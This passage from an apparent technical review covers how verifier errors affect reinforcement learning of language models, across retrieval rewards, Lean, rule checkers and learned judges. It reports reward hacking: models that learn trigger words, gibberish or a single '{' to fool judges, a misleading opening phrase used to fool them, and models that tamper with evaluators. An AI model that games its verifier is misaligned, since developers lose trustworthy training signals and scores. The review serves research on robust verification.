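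Giving reliable sources more weight helps, but if the coastguard's records count as five votes and a tourist website as one, six copied tourist pages can still outvote the coastguard. A better rule would count all the copies as one source. The pipeline would then have to recognise copies, which is difficult if an AI system has reworded each one.

A developer can also limit the search to a trusted collection, as FActScore did with Wikipedia. This makes planting evidence harder but lowers coverage, and errors in the collection remain. OpenFC's rule against pages published after a claim would block evidence planted in response to that claim, but not a false page that was already online. None of these rules deals with text written to manipulate the model reading it, which is a problem for any learned judge.

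Bad labels are harder to correct when they come from false evidence than when they come from a kernel bug. After fixing the kernel, a developer can find the bad labels by rechecking every saved proof, without knowing in advance which ones depended on the bug. With retrieval, someone first has to discover that a particular page is false. If the pipeline recorded the passages behind each verdict, the developer can then relabel the claims that relied on that page. Running the search again may not help, because more websites may have copied the mistake by then.

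## What happens when models are trained on these labels

Wrong labels can change how a model behaves when they are used in training, whereas in an evaluation they distort a score. DeepSeek's small prover, which got past a faulty checker, is one example. Several groups have deliberately added errors to verifiers to see which kinds do lasting damage.

### How a label becomes a learning signal

As described earlier, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and training favours those with above-average rewards. The strength of the effect depends on each answer's *advantage*:

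advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If the verifier accepts two answers out of eight, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected answer gets −0.58. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

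Now suppose the verifier makes random errors, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. As before, let *a* be the false positive rate and *b* the false negative rate, and let *p* be the share of the model's answers that are correct. A correct answer earns 1 − *b* on average and an incorrect one earns *a*, so the mean reward is *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*. Subtracting the mean gives

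- (1 − *p*)(1 − *a* − *b*) for a correct answer,
- −*p*(1 − *a* − *b*) for an incorrect answer.

Both contain the factor *J* = 1 − *a* − *b*, which statisticians call Youden's index. It equals 1 for a perfect verifier, so random errors multiply the learning signal by *J*. For example, suppose the model is right 40% of the time, *a* is 20% and *b* is 30%:

| | Perfect verifier | Verifier with errors |
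|---|---|---|
| Average reward for a correct answer | 1 | 0.7 |
| Average reward for an incorrect answer | 0 | 0.2 |
| Mean reward | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Correct answer, relative to the mean | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Incorrect answer, relative to the mean | −0.4 | −0.2 |

Here *J* is 0.5, and the signal is half as strong. Dividing by the standard deviation usually changes the size of the signal too, but it makes no difference in this example because the mean reward is the same in both columns.

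If *J* is 0, the verifier accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often, so its labels provide no training signal. This is true of a verifier that accepts answers at random and of one that accepts everything. If *J* is negative, the verifier accepts incorrect answers more often than correct ones, so training makes the model worse.

Unlike precision, *J* doesn't depend on how many of the answers are correct. The verifier in the earlier example was much less precise on mostly false claims than on mostly true ones, but *J* is 0.8 for both. A verifier whose "correct" labels are too unreliable to publish may still be good enough for training, as long as its errors are random.

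### Random errors mostly slow learning

Under these assumptions, *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a model trained with any positive *J* eventually reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect verifier, provided it sometimes produces a correct answer to begin with. At *J* = 0.5, it would need roughly twice as many steps.

Their equations also imply that the delay grows late in training. With a perfect verifier, the share of incorrect answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/*t*², where *t* is the number of training steps, but with any false negatives it falls only in proportion to 1/*t*, so cutting the remaining errors by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many steps instead of about three times.

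Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small Qwen model to write Python programs. Its accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when *J* was negative. But real training runs have a fixed length, so slower learning can leave a model less accurate at the end. Gupta and Joshi report that at *J* = 0.3 the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

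Dividing by the standard deviation may explain part of the difference between the two kinds of error. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time. With *a* = 10% and *b* = 60%, the verifier accepts 16% of answers, and the ratio of *J* to the standard deviation is 0.82. Swapping the two rates raises the acceptance rate to 66% and lowers the ratio to 0.63. The signal is about 30% stronger when most errors are false negatives, even though *J* is the same in both cases.

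In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests. Their verifier ran the tests and then, with a chosen probability, reversed the results for all the answers in a group at once. Without errors, the model's score late in training (roughly the share of unit tests it passed) was 0.89. Error rates up to 20% changed the score by less than 0.01, a 30% rate lowered it by about 0.02, and a 40% rate lowered it substantially. The results are imprecise enough that a loss of nearly 0.03 at the 20% rate would also fit the data.

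Reversing every label in a group reverses every advantage in it. If 20% of groups are reversed, four out of five push the model in the right direction and one in the wrong direction, which leaves 0.8 − 0.2 = 60% of the signal, equal to *J*.

At the same *J*, reversing answers individually did more harm than reversing whole groups. The model's best score was 0.864 with individual reversals at a rate of 10%, compared with 0.891 with group reversals and 0.900 without errors. Plesner and colleagues point out that individual errors change which answers in a group rank highest. Only two runs used individual reversals, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

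Some models are also more sensitive to wrong labels than others. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test when 40% of its training questions had reversed rewards, compared with 75.9% when none did. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although *J* was still 0.4.

### False positives that a model can learn to trigger

A model can't learn to cause a random verifier error, because nothing in its answer affects the chance of one. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied *systematic* errors, which depend on the question or the answer, in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a perfect verifier, both models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%. They then added one kind of error at a time to the verifier.

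| Planted error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Delay |
| Rejects all answers in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts numbers close to the right one | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse |

The models learned to avoid the false negatives. When the verifier rejected answers in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo added repeated English words to its answers, which caused the language detector to misidentify the language.

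False positives had more varied effects. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a perfect verifier, 64.3% when the word "Certainly" also earned a reward, and 0.6% when "python" did. In the "Certainly" run, the model put the word at the start and then mostly reasoned correctly. In the "python" run, it wrote Python-like code and invented its output. For the sum above, it gave about −33.05 instead of 79.637. At the start of training, working through a sum earned a reward about one time in five, while including the word "python" always earned one.

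The "python" verifier never rejects a correct answer, so *J* can't fall below zero. The theory for random errors therefore predicts that, at worst, learning stops. The theory fails here because the model can change how often the errors happen. A false positive rate measured before training may be tiny if the model rarely uses the trigger, but it can approach 100% later.

This also explains the plateau when the verifier accepted approximate numbers. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every answer, so the advantages were close to zero and the model had little to learn from. In a variation, the verifier accepted approximate numbers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This halved the range of wrong numbers it accepted but made the final accuracy worse, especially for OLMo. Models trained with a one-sided error seem to learn to overshoot or undershoot.

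Egashira and colleagues explain the different outcomes with a trigger's *conditional advantage*. To calculate it, they score the answers with a perfect verifier and average the advantages of those that contain the trigger. A positive value means that answers with the trigger are better than average. Its effect also depends on how common the trigger is at first:

| | Answers with the trigger are better than average | Answers with the trigger are worse than average |
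|---|---|---|
| Common at first | Plateau | Collapse |
| Rare at first | Trigger spreads, then plateau | Trigger fades |

The bottom-right result is reassuring about rare exploits, but it may not hold for hard theorems. These models could already do a fifth of the sums, so honest answers earned rewards as well as the trigger. If a prover instead makes eight attempts at a theorem, and seven are honest but fail while one exploits a bug, the exploit earns the group's only reward and gets an advantage of +2.65. In the work that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, models that could tamper with their evaluator also did so most readily when rewards for honest work were scarce.

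When a perfect verifier was used at every tenth step, training that had plateaued was mostly just delayed, but preventing a collapse required using one at every second step. The models usually kept the trigger alongside correct reasoning, so they would still have fooled the faulty verifier.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Plesner and colleagues call an imperfect verifier "good enough" in their title, while Zhu and Kang (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. The two studies tested different errors. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a question came up, so a question with reversed rewards in one round would usually have the right ones in the next. Zhu and Kang studied wrong reference answers, which make the verifier reject correct answers to a question every time it comes up.

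Earlier researchers reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned almost as well from incorrect reference answers as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked the supposedly incorrect answers and removed 16.4% of them, mostly because they were correct. When they trained the model on the rest, its accuracy on the MATH-500 test was 9.0 points lower than with correct references, and no higher than when it was rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box. Smaller shares of wrong references lowered accuracy less, by an average of 1.5 points at 10%.

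These wrong references were mistakes the same model had made, so it could easily reproduce them. The model received 149% more reward on average with them than with correct references.

Zhu and Kang also used random numbers from 1 to 1,000 as references, and accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Unlike a randomly reversed reward, a random reference makes the verifier reject almost every answer, including correct ones, so *b* is about 100%, *a* is close to zero and *J* is slightly negative.

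*J* doesn't explain why the model's own mistakes did less damage than random numbers. The model matched its own mistakes more often than the random numbers, which raises *a* and makes *J* more negative. Perhaps using its mistakes as references at least rewarded the model for finishing an answer in the right format.

Human mistakes had similar effects. Zhu and Kang found and corrected errors in 372 of 600 sampled training questions about writing database queries. Five larger models scored 5.7% to 12.1% lower when trained on the original questions than on the corrected ones.

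Naturally occurring false positives can also be fairly harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes training with unit tests that accept some faulty programs. The share of false positives did not grow, and the effect on accuracy on new problems stayed within a margin set in advance. But these averages don't show that nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that an automatic check could have identified beforehand.

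Differences in the type of error don't explain every result. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, even though *J* was zero. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the Qwen model may have memorised the test. It could complete 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%.

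### Rewards from retrieval

Errors in a retrieval pipeline are usually systematic. A web page with the wrong date makes the pipeline reward the same wrong answer every time, as a wrong reference answer would. If the pipeline marks a claim wrong whenever it finds no evidence for it, a model can get more reward by avoiding obscure subjects.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) proposed Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, which gives a response 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Before training, they collected up to ten web pages for each question by searching with a known good answer. During training, BM25 picked the eight most relevant passages, and Qwen3-32B compared them with the whole response without splitting it into claims. This made the process two to four times as fast as using VeriScore.

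They compared this rule with a reward based on VeriScore that gives partial credit. Both methods included a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In the table, lower is better for the first two columns and higher is better for AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges the general quality of responses.

| | Unsupported claims in long responses | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
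|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| With VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| With binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7 |
| With VeriScore reward | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4 |
| With binary reward | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0 |

The two rewards reduced unsupported claims by similar amounts in the larger model, but the VeriScore reward lowered its general quality much more. Chen and colleagues found that the model trained with the VeriScore reward wrote vaguer text and sometimes added true but irrelevant facts, both of which are easy ways to raise the share of supported claims.

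The binary reward was far better on short questions, mainly because the model learned to answer "I don't know", which earns a reward of 1. On PopQA, a set of questions that are often about obscure facts, the larger model declined to answer 55.2% of questions after training. Its wrong answers fell from 71.2% of all questions to 26.8%, while its correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the model had to answer every question, its accuracy was about the same as before training, so training had not erased its factual knowledge.

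A rule that penalises only contradictions doesn't penalise claims that the documents don't mention. The lighthouse response from earlier would get 0, because the coastguard's records contradict the year of automation and a survey contradicts the height. If the model removed those two claims, the response would get 1, whether or not the first keeper really had a tame seal. The model could also add invented details without lowering its score, as long as the documents didn't contradict them.

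Chen and colleagues' results suggest that their models made little use of this loophole. Their evaluation counted a claim as wrong if the documents didn't support it, so invented details would have raised the error rate, but the rate fell sharply. In biographies, the larger model went from 30.0 claims per response to 13.6, while correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Still, more than a third of the claims in its long responses were unsupported after training.

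The rule also favours short responses. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, a response with 30 claims passes 21% of the time and one with 14 claims passes 49% of the time. When Chen and colleagues weakened the penalty for drifting from the original model, the model being trained began to earn rewards with very short, uninformative responses. Another variant gave partial credit based on the share of claims that nothing contradicted. The model then wrote accurate but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell.

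A later comparison, *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), found much smaller benefits. It retrained four models with both rewards, tested them on five sets of questions that call for long answers, and scored the answers with VeriScore's F1.

| | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
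| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two Qwen models that Chen and colleagues had used hardly changed, while the Llama model improved clearly with both rewards. Neither reward was consistently better. The disagreement is probably due in part to the different measures. Chen and colleagues counted only errors in long responses, so a model could score better by leaving claims out, whereas F1 also falls if a response contains too few supported claims.

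Luo and colleagues got better results from using retrieval labels as training examples than from using them as rewards. They used VeriScore to mark each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and had GPT-5 rewrite the final answer to use only the reliable steps. They then trained the model to produce both the marks and the revised answers. This raised Qwen3-8B's score to 69.1 and Llama-3.1-8B's to 71.8. The developers of a method may tune it more carefully than its rivals, so another group should repeat the comparison.

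### Rewards from Lean

Most provers get a reward only for a finished proof, so an attempt that fails at the last step gets the same reward as one that fails at the first. But Lean also reports where errors occur. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, used these reports to score individual tactics as well as whole proofs.

Every tactic in a successful proof scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, because a step can follow Lean's rules without bringing the proof closer to completion. The tactic with the error and everything after it score −0.1. The method subtracts the success rate across attempts from each score, then adds the result to the usual advantage for the whole proof.

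If a quarter of the attempts succeed, a tactic in a successful proof gets an extra 1 − 0.25 = +0.75. In a failed proof, a tactic gets −0.30 before the first error and −0.35 from then on. This 0.05 difference between valid and invalid tactics is small, and it matters most when every attempt fails. The whole-proof advantages are then all zero, but the tactic scores still discourage invalid tactics twice as strongly as valid ones.

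Kim and Yun trained two seven-billion-parameter provers on 10,000 examples. The table shows the share of problems each prover solved within 64 attempts.

| Reward | STP-Lean: miniF2F | STP-Lean: ProofNet | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5: miniF2F | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5: ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 56.7% | 19.1% | 57.2% | 17.7% |
| Whole proofs only | 57.9% | 19.0% | 57.4% | 17.6% |
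| Tactics only | 56.8% | 17.9% | 57.8% | 17.6% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% | 57.8% | 18.5% |

Training with both rewards matched or beat the other two kinds of training, but the gains were small, and STP-Lean's score on ProofNet did not improve. Training with tactic scores alone gave mixed results, perhaps because they do little to reward finishing a proof. The extra scoring added almost no overhead, since Lean already had to check every attempt.

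Lean stopped checking a proof after 15 seconds, so a valid but slow proof received no reward. These false negatives are systematic, and a prover can learn to avoid them. A five-second limit gave the worst results because too few valid proofs finished in time, but limits of 10 or 15 seconds sometimes worked better than 30. Kim and Yun think the shorter limits encouraged concise proofs.

A reward for correctness alone doesn't favor concise proofs. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by ByteDance's Seed-Prover of one 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problem, which takes 4,357 lines of Lean and has 16 times as many characters as the version in ordinary mathematical language. The paper describes such proofs as convoluted, with redundant steps and powerful automation where simpler methods would work. However, rewarding only correctness doesn't always make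 proofs longer. In Kim and Yun's experiment, the average length stayed stable with every type of reward.

Gu and colleagues trained a model to shorten finished proofs. In one version, the reward for a shorter proof that Lean accepted was the fraction of the original length removed, and the reward for an invalid proof was zero. Cutting a proof from 1,000 tokens to 400 would give a reward of 0.6. This version shortened miniF2F proofs by 63.6% on average in a single attempt. Another version was trained on its own successful shortenings and worked on each proof over several rounds. It cut the average length from 334 tokens to 75 on miniF2F and from 1,468 to 811 on PutnamBench.

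After shortening, 28% of the proofs ran at least 1.5 times as fast in Lean, and a model trained on the shortened proofs did 2% better on miniF2F than one trained on the originals.

Length is only a rough measure of readability. One of the shortened proofs establishes a formula for 22/7 − π in 76 tokens instead of 1,097, largely because a few automatic tactics do the algebra. It is much easier to read, but a reader who wants to follow the algebra has to work it out separately.

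## Learned judges compared with existing verifiers

Many training runs on mathematics use a *rule checker* as the verifier, rather than a retrieval pipeline or Lean. A rule checker is an ordinary program that compares a model's final answer with an answer key. Most research on what a learned judge adds to an existing verifier concerns rule checkers. A judge can replace the verifier, review its labels, or handle a step within it that fixed rules can't. A judge that is a poor replacement may still be useful in the other two roles.

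### Replacing a rule checker

Gupta and Joshi report error rates for both approaches on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The rule checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The language model's J was 0.50, compared with 0.90 for the rule checker. They also cite an experiment in which training with judges that were right at most 81% of the time made the model worse, while training with judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it.

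Rule checkers do less well when a correct answer can take many forms. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers on answers from a strong open model. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on the hardest of four problem sets. A checker may fail to match 0.5π with 90°, or "3 hours" with "180 minutes". The checkers rejected a larger share of correct answers when stronger models gave the answers. On general science questions, one checker accepted only 47% of correct answers.

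Better settings can fix some of these errors without a judge. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct but rewritten answers. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one configuration's failures on answers it was supposed to handle. The audit also found a rule that accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, so rule checkers can produce false positives too.

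### Answers that fool a judge

A learned judge can accept a response that contains no answer. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3-70B accepted single symbols, such as a colon, and stock opening phrases 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time. In one training run with a judge that had this weakness, 94% of the model's outputs became just "Thought Process:".

Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of fake answer on 471 problems. The table shows how often three of them fooled a selection of judges. The misleading openings included "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct".

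| Judge | Misleading opening | Empty symbols | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.9% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30.2% | 29.7% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 4.5% | 18.9% | 5.1% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 35.0% | 29.5% | 10.6% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Larger models were generally harder to fool, but the 72-billion-parameter mathematics model was easier to fool with empty symbols than the general model a tenth of its size. The researchers trained their own judge, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B. Training made it more accurate on ordinary answers but raised its failure rate on misleading openings from 21.7% to 35.0%.

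The most robust judge, xVerify, gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a fake answer more chances to mislead the judge. This is plausible, but xVerify was also trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

Developers can train a judge to resist known tricks. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, this cut the average number of false positives during a training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. A new search then found other strings that the improved judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

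These judges are old, and current models probably make fewer mistakes as judges, but the models that could fool them have also improved.

### Several judges with the same mistakes

Using a panel of judges helps less than one might expect. According to Gupta and Joshi, one study found that nine leading models together carried only about two "effective votes". In general, if the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *r*, their average verdict is about as reliable as that of

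*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

independent judges. By this formula, nine judges are worth two when *r* is about 0.44.

The loss from correlation between judges is large. If each judge is wrong 20% of the time, a majority of nine independent judges is wrong only 2% of the time. Two independent judges are both wrong 4% of the time and disagree another 32% of the time, in which case someone has to break the tie. In the same study, more sophisticated ways of combining the nine verdicts recovered at most 11% of the loss from correlation.

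### A second opinion on rejected answers

Rule checkers make nearly all their mistakes by rejecting correct answers, so a judge can review just the answers they reject and skip the ones they accept.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, had two language models re-examine 226,000 answers that a rule checker had rejected. Both models judged 38.5% of the answers correct. A manual review of 200 of these found only one mistake. The most common causes of the wrong rejections were ordinary words in an answer, differences in formatting, and differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

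These errors waste training questions. Early in one run, the rule checker found no correct attempt for 50% of the questions, so the model learned nothing from them. According to the language models' verdicts, only 35% of the questions had no correct attempt.

Xu and colleagues then trained TinyV, a judge with 1.5 billion parameters, to review rejections. Huang and colleagues built a similar hybrid with an untrained judge of the same size. The scores below are averages over each study's own mathematics tests, so they can't be compared between studies.

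| Study and trained model | Rule checker alone | With a judge reviewing rejections | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 57.3 | 25.7% |
| Xu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 51.8 | 54.5 | 6% |
| Xu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.2 | 60.0 | 6% |

TinyV's gains come largely from one of its four tests, HardVerify-Math, which consists of problems whose answers are hard for rules to check. A language model graded that test, and a rule checker graded the other three. On those three, the average gain was 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, though the rule checker may have missed some of the improvement. The researchers also chose training questions on which the rule checker had rejected correct answers, so TinyV had more errors to correct than it would in an ordinary set.

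The type of answer seems to matter more than the choice of judge. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares a rule checker with 13 model-based verifiers on 168 cases and uses both kinds to train models. A strong model-based verifier mattered much more when the training answers were hard to check. A judge adds little when the answers are plain numbers.

A verifier that is more accurate on a fixed set of answers doesn't guarantee better training. Huang and colleagues replaced the untrained judge in their hybrid with R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, which had done better in their accuracy tests. After about 450 steps, the reward rose sharply while the share of answers that GPT-4o considered correct fell. The model being trained had learned to answer with a single "{" or a long stretch of gibberish. Its best score was 55.6, barely above the 55.0 reached with the rule checker, and training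 eventually collapsed.

With xVerify in the same role, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment and training did not collapse. Training with the untrained judge did not collapse either, although empty symbols fooled that judge 23.6% of the time in the separate tests. Huang and colleagues think the model they were training was too weak to discover this weakness, which a stronger model might find.

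Even a robust and accurate judge may improve training only slightly. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify classified answers far more accurately than a standard rule checker, but using it as the reward improved the trained model's score by only 0.8 points.

### When a second opinion pays off

Suppose a rule checker receives 500 correct and 500 wrong answers, and accepts 450 of the correct ones and none of the wrong ones. A judge then reviews the 550 rejected answers and accepts 80% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones.

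| | Rule checker alone | With the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 450 | 490 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0 | 50 |
| Total errors | 50 | 60 |
| Precision | 100% | 90.7% |

The judge recovers 40 correct answers but admits 50 of the 500 wrong ones, so the labels contain 10 more errors than before. It would reduce the total number of errors only if it admitted fewer than 40 wrong answers, which requires a false positive rate below 8%.

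The limit is stricter if false positives do more harm. If one wrong acceptance is as bad as five wrong rejections, the false positive rate must be below 1.6%. For 99% of the "correct" labels to be right, the rate must be just under 1%.

The limit also depends on how many wrong answers the judge reviews. The next table uses the same rule checker and judge but changes the mix of answers.

| Correct and wrong answers | Correct answers recovered | Wrong answers admitted | Highest worthwhile false positive rate |
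|---|---|---|---|
| 900 and 100 | 72 | 10 | 72% |
| 500 and 500 | 40 | 50 | 8% |
| 100 and 900 | 8 | 90 | 0.9% |

In general, suppose the judge accepts a fraction *s* of the correct answers it reviews, a fraction *q* of the rejections are correct, and a false positive is *k* times as bad as a false negative. The judge is worthwhile if its false positive rate is below

*sq* / [*k*(1 − *q*)].

For training with random errors, the limit on added false positives doesn't depend on the mix of answers. The judge cuts the false negative rate from 10% to 2%, so it raises J as long as it adds less than 8 percentage points to the false positive rate.

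The judge in Huang and colleagues' hybrid passes this test. Roughly one in six of the rejected answers was correct. The judge accepted about half of those, and about two-thirds of the answers it accepted were correct. Per 1,000 rejected answers, it would recover about 83 correct ones and admit about 39 wrong ones, a false positive rate of about 5%, compared with a limit of 10% in this case. If 38.5% of rejected answers were correct, as in Xu and colleagues' collection, and both kinds of error were equally bad, a judge with 80% sensitivity could have a false positive rate of up to 50% and still pass.

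The calculation assumes that the false positive rate stays fixed, but training can raise it by teaching the model to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts. A developer therefore needs to test the judge on the model's current answers throughout training.

A judge can also help without changing any labels. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that sends about 10% of the rule checker's rejections to a small judge, estimates how often the checker is wrong, and adjusts the training signal to compensate. This improved scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. No individual answer earns a reward by fooling the judge, but fake answers could still distort the estimate.

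### Rewarding an answer only if Lean proves it

Rule checkers need an answer key. Without one, a developer can reward whichever answer the model gives most often, but this also rewards common mistakes. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) picks a candidate answer by vote among the model's attempts, then uses Lean to determine whether that answer earns a reward.

For each problem, the model writes eight solutions, and the most common answer becomes the candidate. An AI system writes up to eight Lean translations of the problem and candidate answer. The language model QwQ-32B checks whether the translations are faithful and picks one. A prover then makes up to 16 attempts to prove the chosen translation. If an attempt succeeds, every solution with the candidate answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

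Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 competition problems and compared this method with three other rewards, which were based on the true answers, the verdicts of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the most common answer. The table shows average scores over nine tests, five of them in mathematics.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
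| True answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| JURY-RL | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Learned judge | 34.0 | 30.9 | 41.6 |
| Voting alone | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |

JURY-RL did about as well as training on the true answers and beat both the judge and voting on all three models. It also preserved more variety. On the mathematics tests, models trained with JURY-RL found a correct answer in at least one of several attempts more often than those trained on the true answers, by 1.6 to 4.1 points.

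Lean can avoid the kind of mistake the judge made on one problem, which was to find the largest value of *xy*(72 − 3*x* − 4*y*) for positive *x* and *y* with 3*x* + 4*y* < 72. The correct answer is 1,152. The judge assumed that *x* and *y* had to be equal "given the symmetry", although the problem isn't symmetric, and reached the wrong verdict. The Lean proof uses the fact that 3*x*, 4*y* and 72 − 3*x* − 4*y* add up to 72, so their product is at most 24³. Dividing by 12 gives an upper bound of 1,152, which *x* = 8 and *y* = 6 achieve.

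But this pipeline labels answers much less reliably than Lean's kernel checks proofs. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers the pipeline accepted were correct, compared with 75.9% for the judge. The pipeline accepted 88.0% of the correct answers, and the judge accepted 96.1%. Chen and colleagues attribute the false positives mainly to bad translations that the faithfulness check failed to catch.

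Their other figures imply a high false positive rate. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, 50.9% of the candidate answers were correct at the start, but the pipeline accepted 53.0%. Late in training, 67.9% were correct and it accepted 70.7%. If 15.5% of the acceptances were wrong throughout, the pipeline accepted about 17% of the wrong candidates at the start and 34% late in training. It also stores its verdicts, so a wrongly accepted answer is rewarded each time it recurs. These mistakes probably did limited damage because each concerns one answer to one problem, whereas a phrase that makes a learned judge accept wrong answers can work on every problem.

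### What happens when no proof turns up

At the start of that run, the pipeline failed to prove the candidate answer for 47% of the problems, but those answers weren't necessarily wrong. If every attempt at these problems received a reward of zero, the model would learn nothing from them.

Chen and colleagues use a fallback reward that lowers the candidate answer slightly and redistributes credit among the attempts that disagreed with it. Let *α* be the share of attempts that gave the candidate answer. For each dissenting attempt, let *z* be the share of the other dissenters that gave the same answer as it did, and let *m* be the average of *z* over all the dissenters. With a constant *c* of 0.01, the rewards are

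- *α*(*z* − *m*) + *cα*² for a dissenting attempt,
- −*cα* + *cα*² for an attempt with the candidate answer.

Suppose four of the eight attempts answer 12, three answer 15 and one answers 20, and Lean can't prove that 12 is correct. Then *α* is 0.5. For an attempt that answered 15, two of the other three dissenters gave the same answer, so *z* is 2/3. *z* is 0 for the attempt that answered 20, and *m* is 0.5.

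| Answer | Attempts | Reward for each | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | −0.0025 | −0.02 |
| 15 | 3 | +0.0858 | +0.84 |
| 20 | 1 | −0.2475 | −2.42 |

The rewards add up to zero. The candidate gets a slightly negative reward, the runner-up a large positive one, and the rarest answer the most negative, although nobody has checked any of the three. If 12 was correct and the prover failed to prove it, these rewards push the model towards a wrong answer. If 12 was wrong, 15 is probably wrong too, because Chen and colleagues found that 78% to 85% of groups with a wrong candidate contained no correct attempt. The fallback seems to help by keeping the model's answers varied, since it uses little information about which of them is right.

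Giving no reward when there was no proof worked nearly as well for the largest model, averaging 43.2 instead of 43.9. The gap was 1.2 points for Llama and 1.9 for the smallest model.

Another variant rewarded the most common answer even when Lean could not prove it. This gives the same rewards as voting alone, because the most common answer earns 1 with or without a proof. The two should therefore have scored about the same, but the variant scored 28.3 against voting's 32.6 on the smallest model and 34.2 against 41.4 on the largest. Chen and colleagues interpret the low scores as evidence that rewarding unproved answers is harmful, but voting rewards the same answers, so the gap must come from chance or some difference in the setup. On those two models, the gap is larger than JURY-RL's lead over either the judge or voting, so the ranking needs confirmation from repeated runs.

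Lean also made training slower. A training step took about 100 seconds with the true answers. Checking a batch of new answers added about 200 seconds with Lean and 80 with the judge, though stored verdicts reduced this added time later in training.

### Giving a judge evidence from Lean

JURY-RL checks final answers, so an attempt that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning still earns the full reward. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder task of finding the first mistake in a proof written in ordinary language, or confirming that there is none. Lean supplies evidence about individual steps, and a language model gives the final verdict.

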